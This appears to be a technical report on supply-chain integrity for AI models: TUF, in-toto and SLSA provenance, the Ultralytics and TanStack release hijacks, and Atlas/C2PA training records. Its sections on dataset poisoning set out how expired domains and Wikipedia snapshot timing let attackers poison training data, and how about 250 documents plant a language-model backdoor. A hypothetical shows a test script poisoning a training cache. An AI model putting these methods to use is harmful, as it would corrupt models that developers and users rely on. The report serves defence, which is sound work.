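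Vehicle makers also have legal duties under *UN Regulation No 156*, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which came into force on 22 January 2021. According to itemis' *UNECE R156*, a manufacturer needs an audited system for managing updates before a vehicle type can be approved. For each update, the manufacturer records the purpose, the vehicle systems affected, any effect on approved systems and confirmation that the update passed its tests.

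Vehicles can store a software identification number, called an RXSWIN, that links their software to an approval. UL Solutions' *Software Update Management Systems According to UNECE R156* gives the example of steering software, whose number would begin with RX79 because Regulation 79 covers steering. A manufacturer that doesn't store these numbers on the vehicle must declare its software versions to the approval authority and update the declaration whenever the versions change.

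A valid `targets.json` shows that Alder authorised Heron 1.1, but not that anyone considered whether an approval of 1.0 still applied to it. The regulation covers that question for cars, though regulators are still working out the details. Meeting records listed by GlobalAutoRegs show that a UN task force discussed in April 2026 how the identification numbers should apply across other vehicle regulations.

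### Who uses TUF now

Sigstore is the most important TUF deployment for signed models. Anyone checking its short-lived certificates needs the genuine keys of its certificate authority and log, which Sigstore delivers to its clients through a TUF repository.

CNCF's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021) described plans for five keyholders from different companies and regions to create their keys on hardware devices during a live stream. Sigstore requires three of the five to sign the root and targets files, and uses online keys for the snapshot and timestamp files. If each keyholder's key has an independent 5% chance of being stolen, as before, a thief would have about a 0.12% chance of getting at least three. Those three keys would give the thief control of both the root and targets roles, because the same devices sign for both. All five devices are YubiKeys, so one flaw in that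 product could expose all five keys together.

Companies that run their own copy of Sigstore can use TUF in the same way. Petrov (2026) chose it for a private installation because copying new keys and service addresses to every machine by hand was inconvenient. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, uses TUF more directly. Its *Tool release metadata v1* relies on TUF to check signatures, expiry dates and version numbers when users install the foundation's Morphir tools.

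None of these adopters is a model hub. The Update Framework's *Overview* describes software that updates itself, such as Firefox, and package managers for programming languages and operating systems, but doesn't mention hubs. A hub could use TUF, because the framework works the same way whatever the files contain, so it can protect weights as well as programs. Size would be a difficulty, because at the PyPI prototype's rate, a hub with a million models would need a snapshot file of nearly 190 MB before compression. The current specification lets publishers shrink the file by leaving out the digests.

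### What TUF could tell Dogwood

Suppose such a hub existed and gave Alder, Birch and Cedar a delegated role each. If Alder withdrew Heron 1.0, Birch's client would detect this at its next check, but Dogwood's would not, because Dogwood runs Cedar's file, which Cedar still lists as current. TUF records which version each publisher authorises, but has no rule that connects a model to the one it came from. The hub could put the base model's digest in the `custom` field of `targets.json`, but it would have to write its own software to act on that digest.

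If Cedar did withdraw the file, Dogwood would learn that its copy needs replacing. TUF therefore helps Dogwood answer the third of the four questions, whether a file is the version its user should have now, better than a signature alone can. This works only for files that a publisher has released. When Dogwood's agent writes a skill for ordering pumps from a second supplier, no `targets.json` has an entry for it, and the next update check passes as before. When Dogwood trains the model on its own job records, the new weights match no entry either.

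In Uptane, each control unit signs a report of the software version it has installed, which comes a little closer to describing the running system. A similar report from Dogwood's computer would correctly name Cedar's file but omit the agent's notes and skills.

Dogwood could run its own TUF repository and list every skill and memory file as a target. The targets role would then have to sign after almost every job. If staff did this with offline keys, signing would take up much of their day. If a machine did it, the key would have to be online, and TUF prohibits online keys for any role that clients ultimately trust for the files they install. Anyone who broke into that machine could add a skill of their own and sign it as Dogwood.

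## Malicious Ultralytics and TanStack releases that carried valid provenance

The Update Framework protects a release only after Alder has signed it, so it doesn't help if an attacker alters Heron during training or packaging. in-toto and SLSA cover this earlier stage by recording how the release was made. But attackers took over the automated release jobs of Ultralytics in December 2024 and TanStack in May 2026, and published malicious packages with genuine records attached.

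### How in-toto checks that steps fit together

OMS writes its manifests in the in-toto statement format, which is part of a larger framework. Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019), in *in-toto*, designed the framework because projects secured individual steps of their work while attackers changed files between the steps. In one case, attackers broke into a Linux Mint web server and redirected downloads of the operating system to a doctored disk image. Every package in the image was signed, but nobody verified the image itself, and within a couple of hours the attackers controlled about a hundred computers.

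With in-toto, the project's owner signs a layout, which lists the permitted steps, who may carry out each one, and which files it may use and create. Whoever carries out a step then signs a link, a transformation record that lists the command, the input files (materials) and the output files (products). A simplified layout for Heron might look like this:

```
expires:  2027-03-01
prepare   signed by:  data team
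          creates:    corpus.bin
train     signed by:  training cluster
          uses:       corpus.bin, as created by prepare
          creates:    weights.safetensors
package   signed by:  release engineer
          uses:       weights.safetensors, as created by train
          creates:    heron.tar
```

The training cluster's link, with invented digests, would be:

```
step:          train
command:       python train.py
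materials:     corpus.bin            sha256: 88d2...
products:      weights.safetensors   sha256: 6f0b...
return value:  0
signed by:     training cluster
```

Birch receives the layout and the links together with Heron. Its software then makes these checks:

1. Alder must have signed the layout, and the layout must not have expired.
2. Each step needs enough links with valid signatures from permitted keys. For an important step, the layout can require several parties to do the work separately and report the same result.
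3. The files must match from step to step. The digest of `corpus.bin` in the training link has to equal the one in the data team's link.
4. The software runs any further inspections that the layout asks for, such as confirming that a command finished with a return value of 0.

If someone swaps the corpus after the data team has finished with it, the third check fails. If someone leaves out the packaging step, its link is missing and the second check fails.

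Torres-Arias and colleagues analyzed three deployments and estimate that in-toto could have dealt with between 83% and 100% of historical attacks. If an attacker steals a key, the remaining protection depends on whose key it is. Someone with the training cluster's key could sign a false link for `train`, but not for `prepare` or `package`.

### SLSA's build levels and provenance statements

In-toto lets each project decide what to record. SLSA recommends the in-toto format and specifies what the records should contain and how secure the system that writes them has to be. SLSA 1.2, the current version, has two tracks. The Build track covers the process that turns source code into a package. The Source track, new in this version, covers how a revision of the code came about, including whether it went through the project's required review.

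A build platform is a service, such as GitHub Actions, that runs automated jobs for many projects. Its control plane starts each job and records what happened. The project's own commands run in a separate build environment. The Build track's levels describe how well the platform protects the record from those commands and from other jobs.

| Build level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
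| 1 | provenance exists, perhaps unsigned | catches mistakes, but is trivial to forge |
| 2 | a hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | exposes tampering after the build |
| 3 | the platform also isolates builds from each other and keeps signing secrets away from the project's commands | prevents tampering during the build |

A provenance statement gives the package's digest and the platform that built it. According to Martin-Jones's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, it also gives the source repository, the exact commit (a saved revision of the code), details of the workflow (the file that lists the steps for the platform to run), and the date of the entry in Sigstore's transparency log. The statement can also list the dependencies that the build used, but under SLSA, platforms need only make their best effort to list them all, so a build may use a file that its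 provenance doesn't mention.

An engineer has to examine the platform to establish a build level, because the statement's signature doesn't prove one. Checking software then accepts that platform's key up to the level it has earned. The level applies to one build at a time, so Heron-Repair could reach Level 3 even if Heron 1.0 had no provenance.

SLSA's definition of an artefact covers any fixed piece of data, so a training job's weights can have provenance like any other build output. The specification states that SLSA doesn't assess code quality or protect users from a producer who intentionally publishes malware.

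### Ultralytics, December 2024

Ultralytics is a Python package for training and running computer-vision models. In December 2024, an attacker published malicious versions 8.3.41, 8.3.42, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 on PyPI. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* describes two rounds of releases, which left different traces.

The project used Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI accepts uploads from a named workflow that identifies itself with a short-lived token, so maintainers don't need to store a long-lived password. PyPI can attach a publish attestation to each such upload. Martin-Jones explains that this attestation contains less than SLSA provenance. It shows which trusted publisher uploaded the release.

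The packages in the first round came through the project's own workflow and had valid attestations. Investigators used the attestations and the transparency log to rule out a stolen password early on. The malicious code therefore had to be in the source repository or to have entered during the build. Investigators later found that the attacker had targeted the workflow's cache, which stores files so that jobs don't have to download them again.

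In the second round, the attacker used a long-lived PyPI token that the workflow could still access, possibly left over from before the project adopted Trusted Publishing. These releases had no publish attestations and matched nothing in the source repository, so PyPI could tell that they had been published a different way.

PyPI expects attacks of this type to become less effective once installation tools record which provenance each package should have. That is a fair forecast for the second round, because such a tool would have detected the missing attestations. The first-round packages would still have passed the check, since they came from the expected workflow.

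### TanStack, 11 May 2026

TanStack publishes JavaScript libraries for building websites. On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. The most popular affected package, react-router, has more than 12.7 million downloads a week, according to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*.

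TanStack's *Postmortem*, which founder Tanner Linsley wrote on the day of the attack, reports that the malware copied passwords and access keys from any computer that installed it, then published infected versions of other packages the victim maintained. The wider campaign, which its perpetrators call Mini Shai-Hulud, had been active since 29 April, according to the security company Socket, cited in heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) counts more than 170 affected packages, including some from the AI developer Mistral and the automation company UiPath.

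Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was one of the victims. The company reports in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* that outside investigators found no tampering in the production code it delivers to users.

An outsider proposed a change to TanStack's code, and an automated job ran the proposed code before anyone approved it. That code planted files in a cache that the release job also used. Hours later, a maintainer merged two legitimate changes, each of which started the release job. The job loaded the planted files, whose code took the job's short-lived login token and uploaded packages directly to npm.

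Nobody stole an npm password, and NVD's *CVE-2026-45321*, the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, confirms that the attacker did not modify the release workflow. The provenance on the malicious packages included these details:

```
builder:     github.com/actions/runner/github-hosted
repository:  TanStack/router
workflow:    release.yml, main branch
```

All three lines are correct. According to SLSA, the attestations are indistinguishable from those on legitimate packages. But the planted code had broken the tests, so the job skipped the workflow's publishing step, and GitHub marked both runs as failed. The packages had already been published from another part of the job.

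Outside researchers recognised the malicious content of the packages and reported them about half an hour after the first upload. TanStack had no alerts on its own releases. Linsley thinks the broken tests were lucky, and that a more careful attacker might have kept publishing unnoticed for hours longer.

Removing the packages was also slow, because npm doesn't let publishers withdraw a version that other packages depend on. TanStack could only mark the versions as deprecated and wait for npm's staff to delete them. In a repository that uses TUF, the publisher could have withdrawn them by signing a new `targets.json`.

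TanStack has since stopped running outsiders' code in that way and tightened its account security. Masiero reports in *After cyberattacks* that the project is also considering accepting proposed changes by invitation only. This would block the route the attacker used, but also shut out strangers with useful fixes, whom open-source projects normally welcome.

### Claims of "Build Level 3" and "first case"

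Kurmi (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, wrote in an early report that the packages had valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations. SLSA agrees that the signatures were valid but rejects the level. Npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2, where nobody guarantees that builds are isolated from each other. At Level 3 the platform has to ensure that:

- one build can't put false entries in a cache that another build uses;
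- a build can't reach the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance;
- one build can't influence the environment of a later one.

SLSA finds that the TanStack attack violated all three. SLSA has a reputation to defend, but its correction can be checked against TanStack's account. A build can't meet Level 3 if its release job loads a cache that an outsider's job can fill.

The SLSA project adds that a Level 3 platform would have blocked this attack, which seems right because the attacker needed the shared cache. But the setting that let an outsider's code run is outside SLSA's scope, and attackers can exploit it in other ways. On GitHub, a project currently reaches Level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing its own, so users still have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

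CybelAngel calls the TanStack releases the first documented case of malicious npm packages with valid provenance. Neither TanStack nor SLSA repeats this claim, which covers only npm. On PyPI, the first round of malicious Ultralytics releases carried valid but less detailed attestations 17 months earlier.

### An authentic process and a sound one

In both incidents, the provenance record correctly named the process that produced the release, but an attacker had taken over that process. The attestations on the first Ultralytics releases and on the TanStack packages established which process was used. Many users would also have taken them as evidence that the process did only what its owner intended.

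Defenders of provenance answer that SLSA never guaranteed harmless content, and the specification supports them on this. According to SLSA, provenance records what happened, and users apply their own policy to decide whether that was good enough. Policy would have been little help in the TanStack case, though, and the SLSA project acknowledges that no rule applied to the attestation afterwards could have made up for the hijacked build. The malicious releases would have passed a rule requiring the expected platform, repository and workflow. They would probably also have passed a rule requiring reviewed source code, since they started from changes that a maintainer had merged.

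They also answer that the records speed up investigations. The Ultralytics case supports this, because the attestations helped investigators separate the two rounds and see where to look. The TanStack case provides less evidence. TanStack traced the intrusion within about two hours of the last upload, but it credits outside researchers with the discovery and doesn't say the attestations helped.

SLSA suggests two checks that could have exposed the TanStack packages. One is an alert whenever a package appears during a failed run, which needs information that standard provenance tools don't check. The other is to have outside parties rebuild the package on their own machines and compare the results, which works if the build normally gives identical results. These parties have to be independent, because one attack can compromise them all if they run the same vulnerable software.

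An in-toto layout might have caught the attack too, depending on where the signing keys were kept. A layout can require a test step to return 0, and TanStack's tests had failed. If the tests had run on a separate machine with its own key, the attacker would have had no valid link showing that the malicious packages passed. But if the release job had also held that key, the planted code could perhaps have signed a false link. More signed steps therefore add little protection if one compromised job can sign for all of them.

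### What this means for a training pipeline

Suppose Alder trains Heron 1.2 with an automated job that signs the weights under the job's own identity. A contributor proposes a change to a test script, and the system runs the script with access to a cache of prepared training text. The script alters the text so that the next model contains a backdoor. The model's provenance correctly lists Alder's repository, commit and workflow, and Birch fine-tunes the model.

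Alder would probably take longer than TanStack to discover a malicious release. The TanStack malware was a 2.3 MB script inside each package, where researchers could read it and compare it with earlier attacks. A backdoor in a model is spread across numbers that nobody can read in this way, and it may not cause any tests to fail.

Rebuilding is also harder, because repeating a large training run costs about as much as the original and may not produce identical weights. SLSA does not require reproducible builds, partly because some builds can't easily be made reproducible.

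Preventing the attack is therefore more important for a model than for a JavaScript library, but isolation conflicts with common training practice. Long runs restart from saved checkpoints, and several runs may share prepared data. Level 3 doesn't allow outside influences on a build unless the build's declared parameters include them. Alder could keep its checkpoints and shared data if it declared each one as an input, with a digest that the job checks on loading. The altered text would then fail the check before training started. Alder would have to compute the digest before an attacker could reach the data, and store the digest where the test script couldn't change it.

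Alder's hardware is another difficulty. A laboratory may connect its own GPU cluster to a hosted service like GitHub Actions. If the service gives the cluster credentials for producing provenance, SLSA requires both to meet the level's requirements. A well-protected service can't make up for a cluster on which every job can read every other job's files. Trusted hardware could show which training program the cluster loaded, but the right program can still train on poisoned text.

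Alder can also deny the training job permission to publish. TanStack notes that Trusted Publishing doesn't review individual releases, so any code running in the approved workflow can publish. Alder could have the training job save its weights to a holding area, and have a release engineer sign them on another machine after testing. The engineer might still approve a backdoored model, but the planted code could no longer publish one by itself.

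Software that Alder downloads for training is another risk. Ultralytics is a training tool, so a laboratory that installed one of the bad versions would have run the attacker's code on its training machines. Level 3 provenance for Heron wouldn't cover that software, so Alder would have to check each package separately and pin its exact version by digest.

Dogwood probably won't check all these records before it downloads Cedar's file. It can instead use a SLSA verification summary, in which a trusted party checks the attestations and signs a single result. Dogwood then relies on that party's judgement and on the rules it applied, which could include a ban on releases from failed runs.

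None of these measures helps if the training text was already poisoned when Alder's data team collected it. In the layout above, `prepare` is the first step, so in-toto has no earlier product to compare its input with. SLSA likewise traces a product back only to source that people have written or reviewed. Much of Heron's training text would come from web pages that nobody at Alder wrote or read.

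## Records of training data for web-scale datasets

Alder can get web data for training Heron as a snapshot or as a list of addresses. A snapshot is a stored copy. Wikipedia publishes snapshots, and so does Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly copies a large part of the web. A list gives only the addresses, so each user has to download the pages or images. LAION-5B, for example, consists of five billion image addresses with captions, and the images would fill several hundred terabytes. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues explain in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that publishers choose lists because of storage costs, privacy and copyright.

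### Why a signed list leaves the images unsigned

Suppose Alder wants a version of Heron that understands photographs of appliances, and uses a list from Elm, an invented archive. One entry looks like this:

```
address:  http://oldpumps.example/114.jpg
caption:  drain pump from a washing machine
```

Elm signs the list, and Alder verifies the signature, so Alder knows that Elm published these addresses and captions. Alder's program then visits each address and downloads whatever the person who controls the website at that moment chooses to send. If oldpumps.example has a new owner, Alder may receive a different picture under Elm's caption. Elm's signature still matches because the list hasn't changed.

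Digests help only if they are computed from the image itself. LAION released one version of its data with digests, but computed them from each image's address and caption. Elm could instead hash each image when first collecting it, and add the digest to the entry. Alder's program would then discard any image with a different digest. This would stop any substitution made after Elm computed the digest, but not an earlier one.

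Requiring matching digests also excludes many harmless images. Carlini and colleagues had an original 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions 3M, a list of 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. The other 1.8 million had changed, probably in most cases for innocent reasons, such as a website resizing or recompressing its photographs. A user who kept only the images with matching digests would have discarded 62% of those still available.

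A perceptual hash, which gives similar values for images that look alike, would keep most of them. But an attacker can design a harmful image to match a given perceptual hash, so this looser check wouldn't reliably stop an attack.

Alder can also hash the images as they arrive and keep the copies. Those digests would identify exactly what Heron trained on, which would help a later investigation, but they wouldn't show that Elm had seen the same images.

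### What an attacker could have altered in 2023

People rent domain names and sometimes let them lapse, after which anyone can register them. Carlini and colleagues found expired domains in all ten datasets they checked. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have gained control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000) for $60. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out because its publisher had spent nearly a year collecting it, and some domains had lapsed in that time.

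The researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset to find out whether anyone still downloaded the lists. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They returned an error message instead of an image each time.

The researchers tested the effect on their own machines by replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in a copy of LAION-400M and training a model on the result. In 60% of attempts, the model misclassified a chosen picture, and in more than 90%, a safety filter wrongly flagged one. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of a real attack of this kind and found none.

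Snapshots have a different weakness. A malicious edit made just before Wikipedia takes a snapshot stays in that snapshot permanently, even though editors often undo vandalism on the site within minutes. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the articles in an English Wikipedia snapshot, though they expected bans and limits on editing to keep the real figure lower. A digest can't detect the edit, because Wikipedia would compute the digest from the already poisoned snapshot.

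In response, six datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions 3M, added SHA-256 digests of their images. The researchers also added an optional digest check to img2dataset, the program behind about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. Digests help only if download programs check them. Two older datasets of faces already had digests, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each checked them. Three datasets published after the study first appeared had no digests at all.

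For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in a random order, or holding back each snapshot while trusted moderators corrected it. If the time for corrections were extended from five minutes to a day, the share of vandalism removed would rise from 50% to 90%.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

Earlier research usually measured poisoning as a percentage of the training data. This implied that larger models are safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to supply more poisoned text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text, which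 taught the models to produce gibberish in response to a certain phrase.

With 250 documents the backdoor worked at every size, and with 100 it didn't work. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this made little difference. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads), so their share of the largest models' 260 billion training tokens was:

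250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

For the 600-million-weight models the share was 0.0035%, about 20 times as high.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and barely changed when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

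These experiments don't show that 250 documents could corrupt a finished commercial model. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and more complex backdoors may need more examples. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors planted in early training survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

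Even so, the result means that a record complete enough to satisfy most auditors could still leave more than enough untraced text for an attack. Suppose Alder trains on 260 billion tokens and can trace 99.99% of them to a known source with a matching digest. The remaining 0.01% is 26 million tokens, about 62 times as much text as the 250 poisoned documents contained.

Complete coverage wouldn't rule out an attack either, since Elm may have recorded a page that was already poisoned. But once someone discovers the poison, Alder can search the record for the page's digest and find which models trained on it. Maruseac (2025), in *From Model to Trust*, gives this kind of search as one aim of extending OpenSSF Model Signing to datasets.

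### How often licence records are wrong

Missing a tiny fraction of a corpus matters less for licensing than for security, but licence records have much larger gaps. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) audited 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections for fine-tuning. Annotators gathered each dataset's licence information and looked for a licence that its authors had given to the data itself, not just to the accompanying code. Where they found several, they applied the strictest terms. They sorted the licences by whether they allowed commercial, non-commercial or only academic use, and compared their findings with the entries on three websites.

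| Website | No licence given | Agrees with the audit | Too permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% |

The agreement figures overstate how accurately the websites record licences, because they include datasets for which neither the website nor the audit found one. The audit found a licence for 1,288 datasets, and Hugging Face had the right category for 260 of these, or 20%. The last column, on the other hand, counts a blank entry as too permissive if the real licence restricted use. Wrong labels are less common than blanks but more likely to mislead. Of the 432 datasets that the audit found restricted to non-commercial or academic use, Hugging Face listed 122 as open to commercial use.

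Longpre and colleagues think contributors often applied the licence of a project's code to its data. Repackaging makes this worse, since a dataset may pass through several collections until nobody remembers its original source. The audit records the licence that a dataset's creators chose, but they may have had no right to grant it if they copied other people's posts from a website.

A dataset with a correct licence label may still lack the documents the licence requires. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let people reuse a work if they pass on the licence text and copyright notices. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that 96.5% of the datasets with such labels in their sample didn't include the licence text. Of the models trained on datasets that had both the text and a copyright notice, only 27.59% kept the notice.

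Many models have no usable record of their data. Jewitt and colleagues started with 152,246 models on Hugging Face, mostly ones that at least one user had liked. They could link only 39,942 of them, about 26%, to an identifiable training dataset, even when they counted datasets listed for a model's ancestors.

### What machine-readable formats record

Several machine-readable formats let publishers describe data. SPDX and CycloneDX began as formats for a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. SPDX (2024) now also covers AI models and datasets, and their provenance, integrity and licences. Its AI and Dataset profiles are optional sets of rules for describing them. CycloneDX ML-BOM is a similar extension. Jewitt and colleagues say it treats models as components with licence obligations and a provenance.

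Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is specifically for datasets. A publisher gives the dataset's name, description and licence, and lists its files with their addresses and digests. Version 1.1, which MLCommons (2026) announced in February, adds machine-readable lineage and usage policies. The Open Data Institute (ODI) names Common Crawl among the new adopters.

The formats mix facts that a user can check against the data with claims that the user has to believe.

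| Field | Format | Can a user check it against the data? |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 digest of a file | Croissant | yes |
| File size | Croissant | yes, but a different file can have the same size |
| Integrity information | SPDX | yes, if it includes a digest |
| Name and description | Croissant | only by reading the data and judging |
| Licence | Croissant | no, it is the publisher's word |
| Declared licence | SPDX | no, it is the publisher's word |
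| Concluded licence | SPDX | no, it is the record writer's judgement |
| Creator, supplier and distributor | SPDX | no |
| Usage policy | Croissant 1.1 | no |

SPDX's *Dataset* profile requires both a declared and a concluded licence for each dataset. This is a sensible response to the errors that Longpre and colleagues found, because someone who disagrees with the publisher's label can record a different conclusion without deleting the label. It works only if the person writing the record investigates the licence rather than copying the declared one into both fields.

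Each Croissant digest belongs to a file, so Elm needs to choose carefully which file to describe. If the file is Elm's list of addresses, a matching digest proves no more about the images than Elm's signature did. Publishers can also enter a digest incorrectly. An example in MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* has a "sha256" value with 32 hexadecimal digits, half the required length, so no file could match it.

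MLCommons hopes that software will use the new policies to enforce consent and licensing automatically. If licence entries were wrong as often as they are on Hugging Face, the software would often enforce the wrong licence, and nobody would check the entry before training started. Jewitt and colleagues similarly object that CycloneDX and other compliance tools assume licence information exists and is reliable.

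None of these descriptions proves what happened between download and training. Alder removes duplicates, filters out unsuitable pages and converts the rest into tokens, so the final training set matches none of Elm's digests. In *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) say that current pipelines can't fully verify this step. Signed C2PA records can describe where a photograph came from, and cryptographic proofs can tie a training run to a particular dataset, but Alder would still need a transformation record for the processing in between.

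### Data that an agent gathers at work

Dogwood's agent collects customers' messages, suppliers' web pages and notes on its own work. When Dogwood trains the model on the job records, all of this can become training data, and no publisher has listed or signed it.

Carlini and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with Common Crawl, which has no trusted original to compare against and no curator who can spot malicious edits. They suggest that users might accept an item only if it appears on many different websites. That wouldn't work for Dogwood, because a customer's message about a leaking boiler exists in only one place.

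Dogwood has one advantage over Alder. Its own system receives the data first, so it can save each message and web page in full, with a digest, the time and the sender's account. Saving only the address of a supplier's page would recreate the problem with Elm's list. Even a full record wouldn't show whether the customer had told the truth.

Getting text into Dogwood's training data is also easier than buying an expired domain, since anyone who can book a repair can do it. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning results suggest that Dogwood can't count on thousands of honest job records to dilute a few malicious ones. Nobody has tested how many fake bookings would plant a backdoor in an agent like Dogwood's, so a record of who sent each message would mainly help Dogwood trace and remove bad data afterwards.

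The job records also contain the agent's own decisions. If the agent was wrong to order from the second supplier, training on that job could teach the next version to repeat the mistake. Dogwood would therefore need to record which weights and skills the agent used for each job. Otherwise, if Dogwood later found a fault in one skill, it couldn't tell which training examples that skill had affected.

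## Atlas and signed records of each training step

Alder prepares its data and trains Heron 1.0 in several steps, and Birch and Cedar then change the model. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a framework that writes a signed transformation record for each of these steps and links it to the records before it. The three researchers work at Intel Labs, and their prototype uses trusted hardware in Intel's processors.

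### Whom the design guards against

Companies often pay someone else to run their training. Birch might rent machines from Fir, an invented cloud company, which would handle the repair records and the weights before Birch saw the result. Fir could poison the data or skip part of the training to save money. Spoczynski and colleagues sort the parties by whether the design depends on their honesty.

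| Party | In the Heron example | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact producers | Alder, Birch, Cedar | no |
| Companies that run training for others | Fir | no |
| Hubs | the site that hosts Heron | no |
| Transparency service | whoever runs the log of records | yes |
| Verifiers | a regulator, or Dogwood when it checks a model | yes |
| Model users | Dogwood | yes |

An attacker succeeds by getting the transparency service to sign a doctored model or its record. The design assumes that the hardware works correctly and that everyone keeps their keys secure. It doesn't cover physical attacks on the machines or side-channel attacks, in which someone infers secrets from clues such as timing.

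Dogwood's place in the table is less certain than it looks, because Dogwood becomes a producer once it retrains the model, and the threat model includes producers who hide what they used.

### What the client measures

The company running the training installs a program called the attestation client. For Birch's fine-tuning on Fir's machines, it would work as follows:

1. The client hashes Heron 1.0 and the repair records, and asks a verification service to check both.
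2. It checks the machine's hardware and software before the job starts.
3. During the job, it tracks the training settings and any changes to the data and weights.
4. When the job ends, it hashes the new weights and writes a record with the digests of all inputs and outputs. It adds the digest of each verified input's own record, signs the result with a key that the trusted hardware generated, and sends it to the log.

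In step 1, the verification service confirms that the expected party signed the input's record and that the input matches the digest in the log. It then examines the hardware evidence for the step that produced the input and follows the earlier records back as far as the verifier's policy requires.

Spoczynski and colleagues call the log's reference digests "golden values", meaning known good ones. Someone can establish the right digest for a standard training program in advance. But nobody knows the digest of fine-tuned weights until training ends, so the log can only store what the client reported. A match shows only that the weights haven't changed since the client reported their digest.

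The records contain digests instead of data, so Birch can keep its customers' repair records private and still commit itself to having used them.

### C2PA manifests for models and datasets

The prototype writes its records as manifests, in a format from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that first applied it to photographs and news. A manifest is a signed set of assertions about when, where and how someone made or changed a file. C2PA requires every standard manifest to include at least one assertion about actions, such as creating the file from nothing. It calls the files used to make a new file "ingredients".

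C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends this to models and datasets. A photograph file can contain its own manifest, but dataset formats have no place to embed one, so the publisher stores the manifest separately, with the dataset's address. A fine-tuned model has two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset.

An adapter has the same two ingredients, but C2PA offers two ways to describe a system that uses an adapter. The manifest of the system's output can name only the adapter, but then readers must already know that an adapter can't run without its base model. The manifest can instead name both as an ensemble, a group of models working together, which is clearer but lists the base model twice. C2PA hasn't yet written guidance on ensembles.

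C2PA suggests tracking versions by treating each checkpoint as a separate model, with the previous checkpoint and the training data as its ingredients. Users can then trace two later releases to the checkpoint they share. C2PA also accepts a manifest for the final model alone if there are no intermediate checkpoints or the publisher won't release versions from them. A valid manifest can therefore record months of training as a single step. If Alder changed its data halfway through, a reader might learn which datasets it used but not when.

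### The first two changes as a chain

With invented digests, the records for Birch's and Cedar's changes would contain the following:

| | Birch fine-tunes | Cedar quantises |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Heron 1.0, `2f19...`; repair records, `a40b...` | Heron-Repair, `e85a...` |
| Digests of the inputs' records | `91d3...`; `d6c2...` | `5c7e...` |
| Output | Heron-Repair, `e85a...` | 4-bit Heron-Repair, `71c0...` |
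| Digest of this record | `5c7e...` | `0ab8...` |

Two values connect the columns. The file digest `e85a...` shows that Cedar started from the file Birch produced, the same match that in-toto makes between steps. The record digest `5c7e...` also identifies which signed record of that file Cedar relied on. If Birch later found that its repair records included data it had no right to use, it could sign a second record that listed the same output but a dataset it was allowed to use. The file digests would still match, but the second record would have a different digest, so Dogwood could tell that it wasn't the one Cedar's client had checked.

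### Loops and branches

Model development can branch and repeat. Several companies may fine-tune Heron 1.0, and their signed records would all contain `91d3...`. Dogwood's agent produces job records, Dogwood trains on them, and the updated agent produces more. The signed records of these updates form a chain rather than a loop, because each round creates weights with a new digest, and a signed record can only contain digests of records that already exist. The record of the third update, for example, points back to the record of the second.

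Spoczynski and colleagues store such histories in two structures. One is an append-only Merkle tree, as in other transparency logs. But if every record went into a single tree, checking a long history would mean working through an ever larger structure.

The log can therefore give each pipeline, or each round of updates, a tree of its own, and include the previous tree's root in the new one:

root₄₀ = H(records of update 40, root₃₉)

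A verifier who has already checked Dogwood's first 39 updates then only needs to examine the new tree. Spoczynski and colleagues let whoever runs the log choose the number of trees, because that number affects both speed and security.

### What Intel's hardware adds

The prototype uses Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which isolate a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer) from the physical computer that hosts it. Software inside the virtual machine can request a quote, a signed statement of the virtual machine's state. *TEE attestation*, the documentation of an unrelated product also called Atlas, lists a quote's contents: measurements of the software that started up and of its later state, the platform's security status, 64 bytes that the user chooses, and a signature from an Intel component. Those 64 bytes can hold two SHA-256 digests, so a program can use them to tie the quote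 to a file or a signing key.

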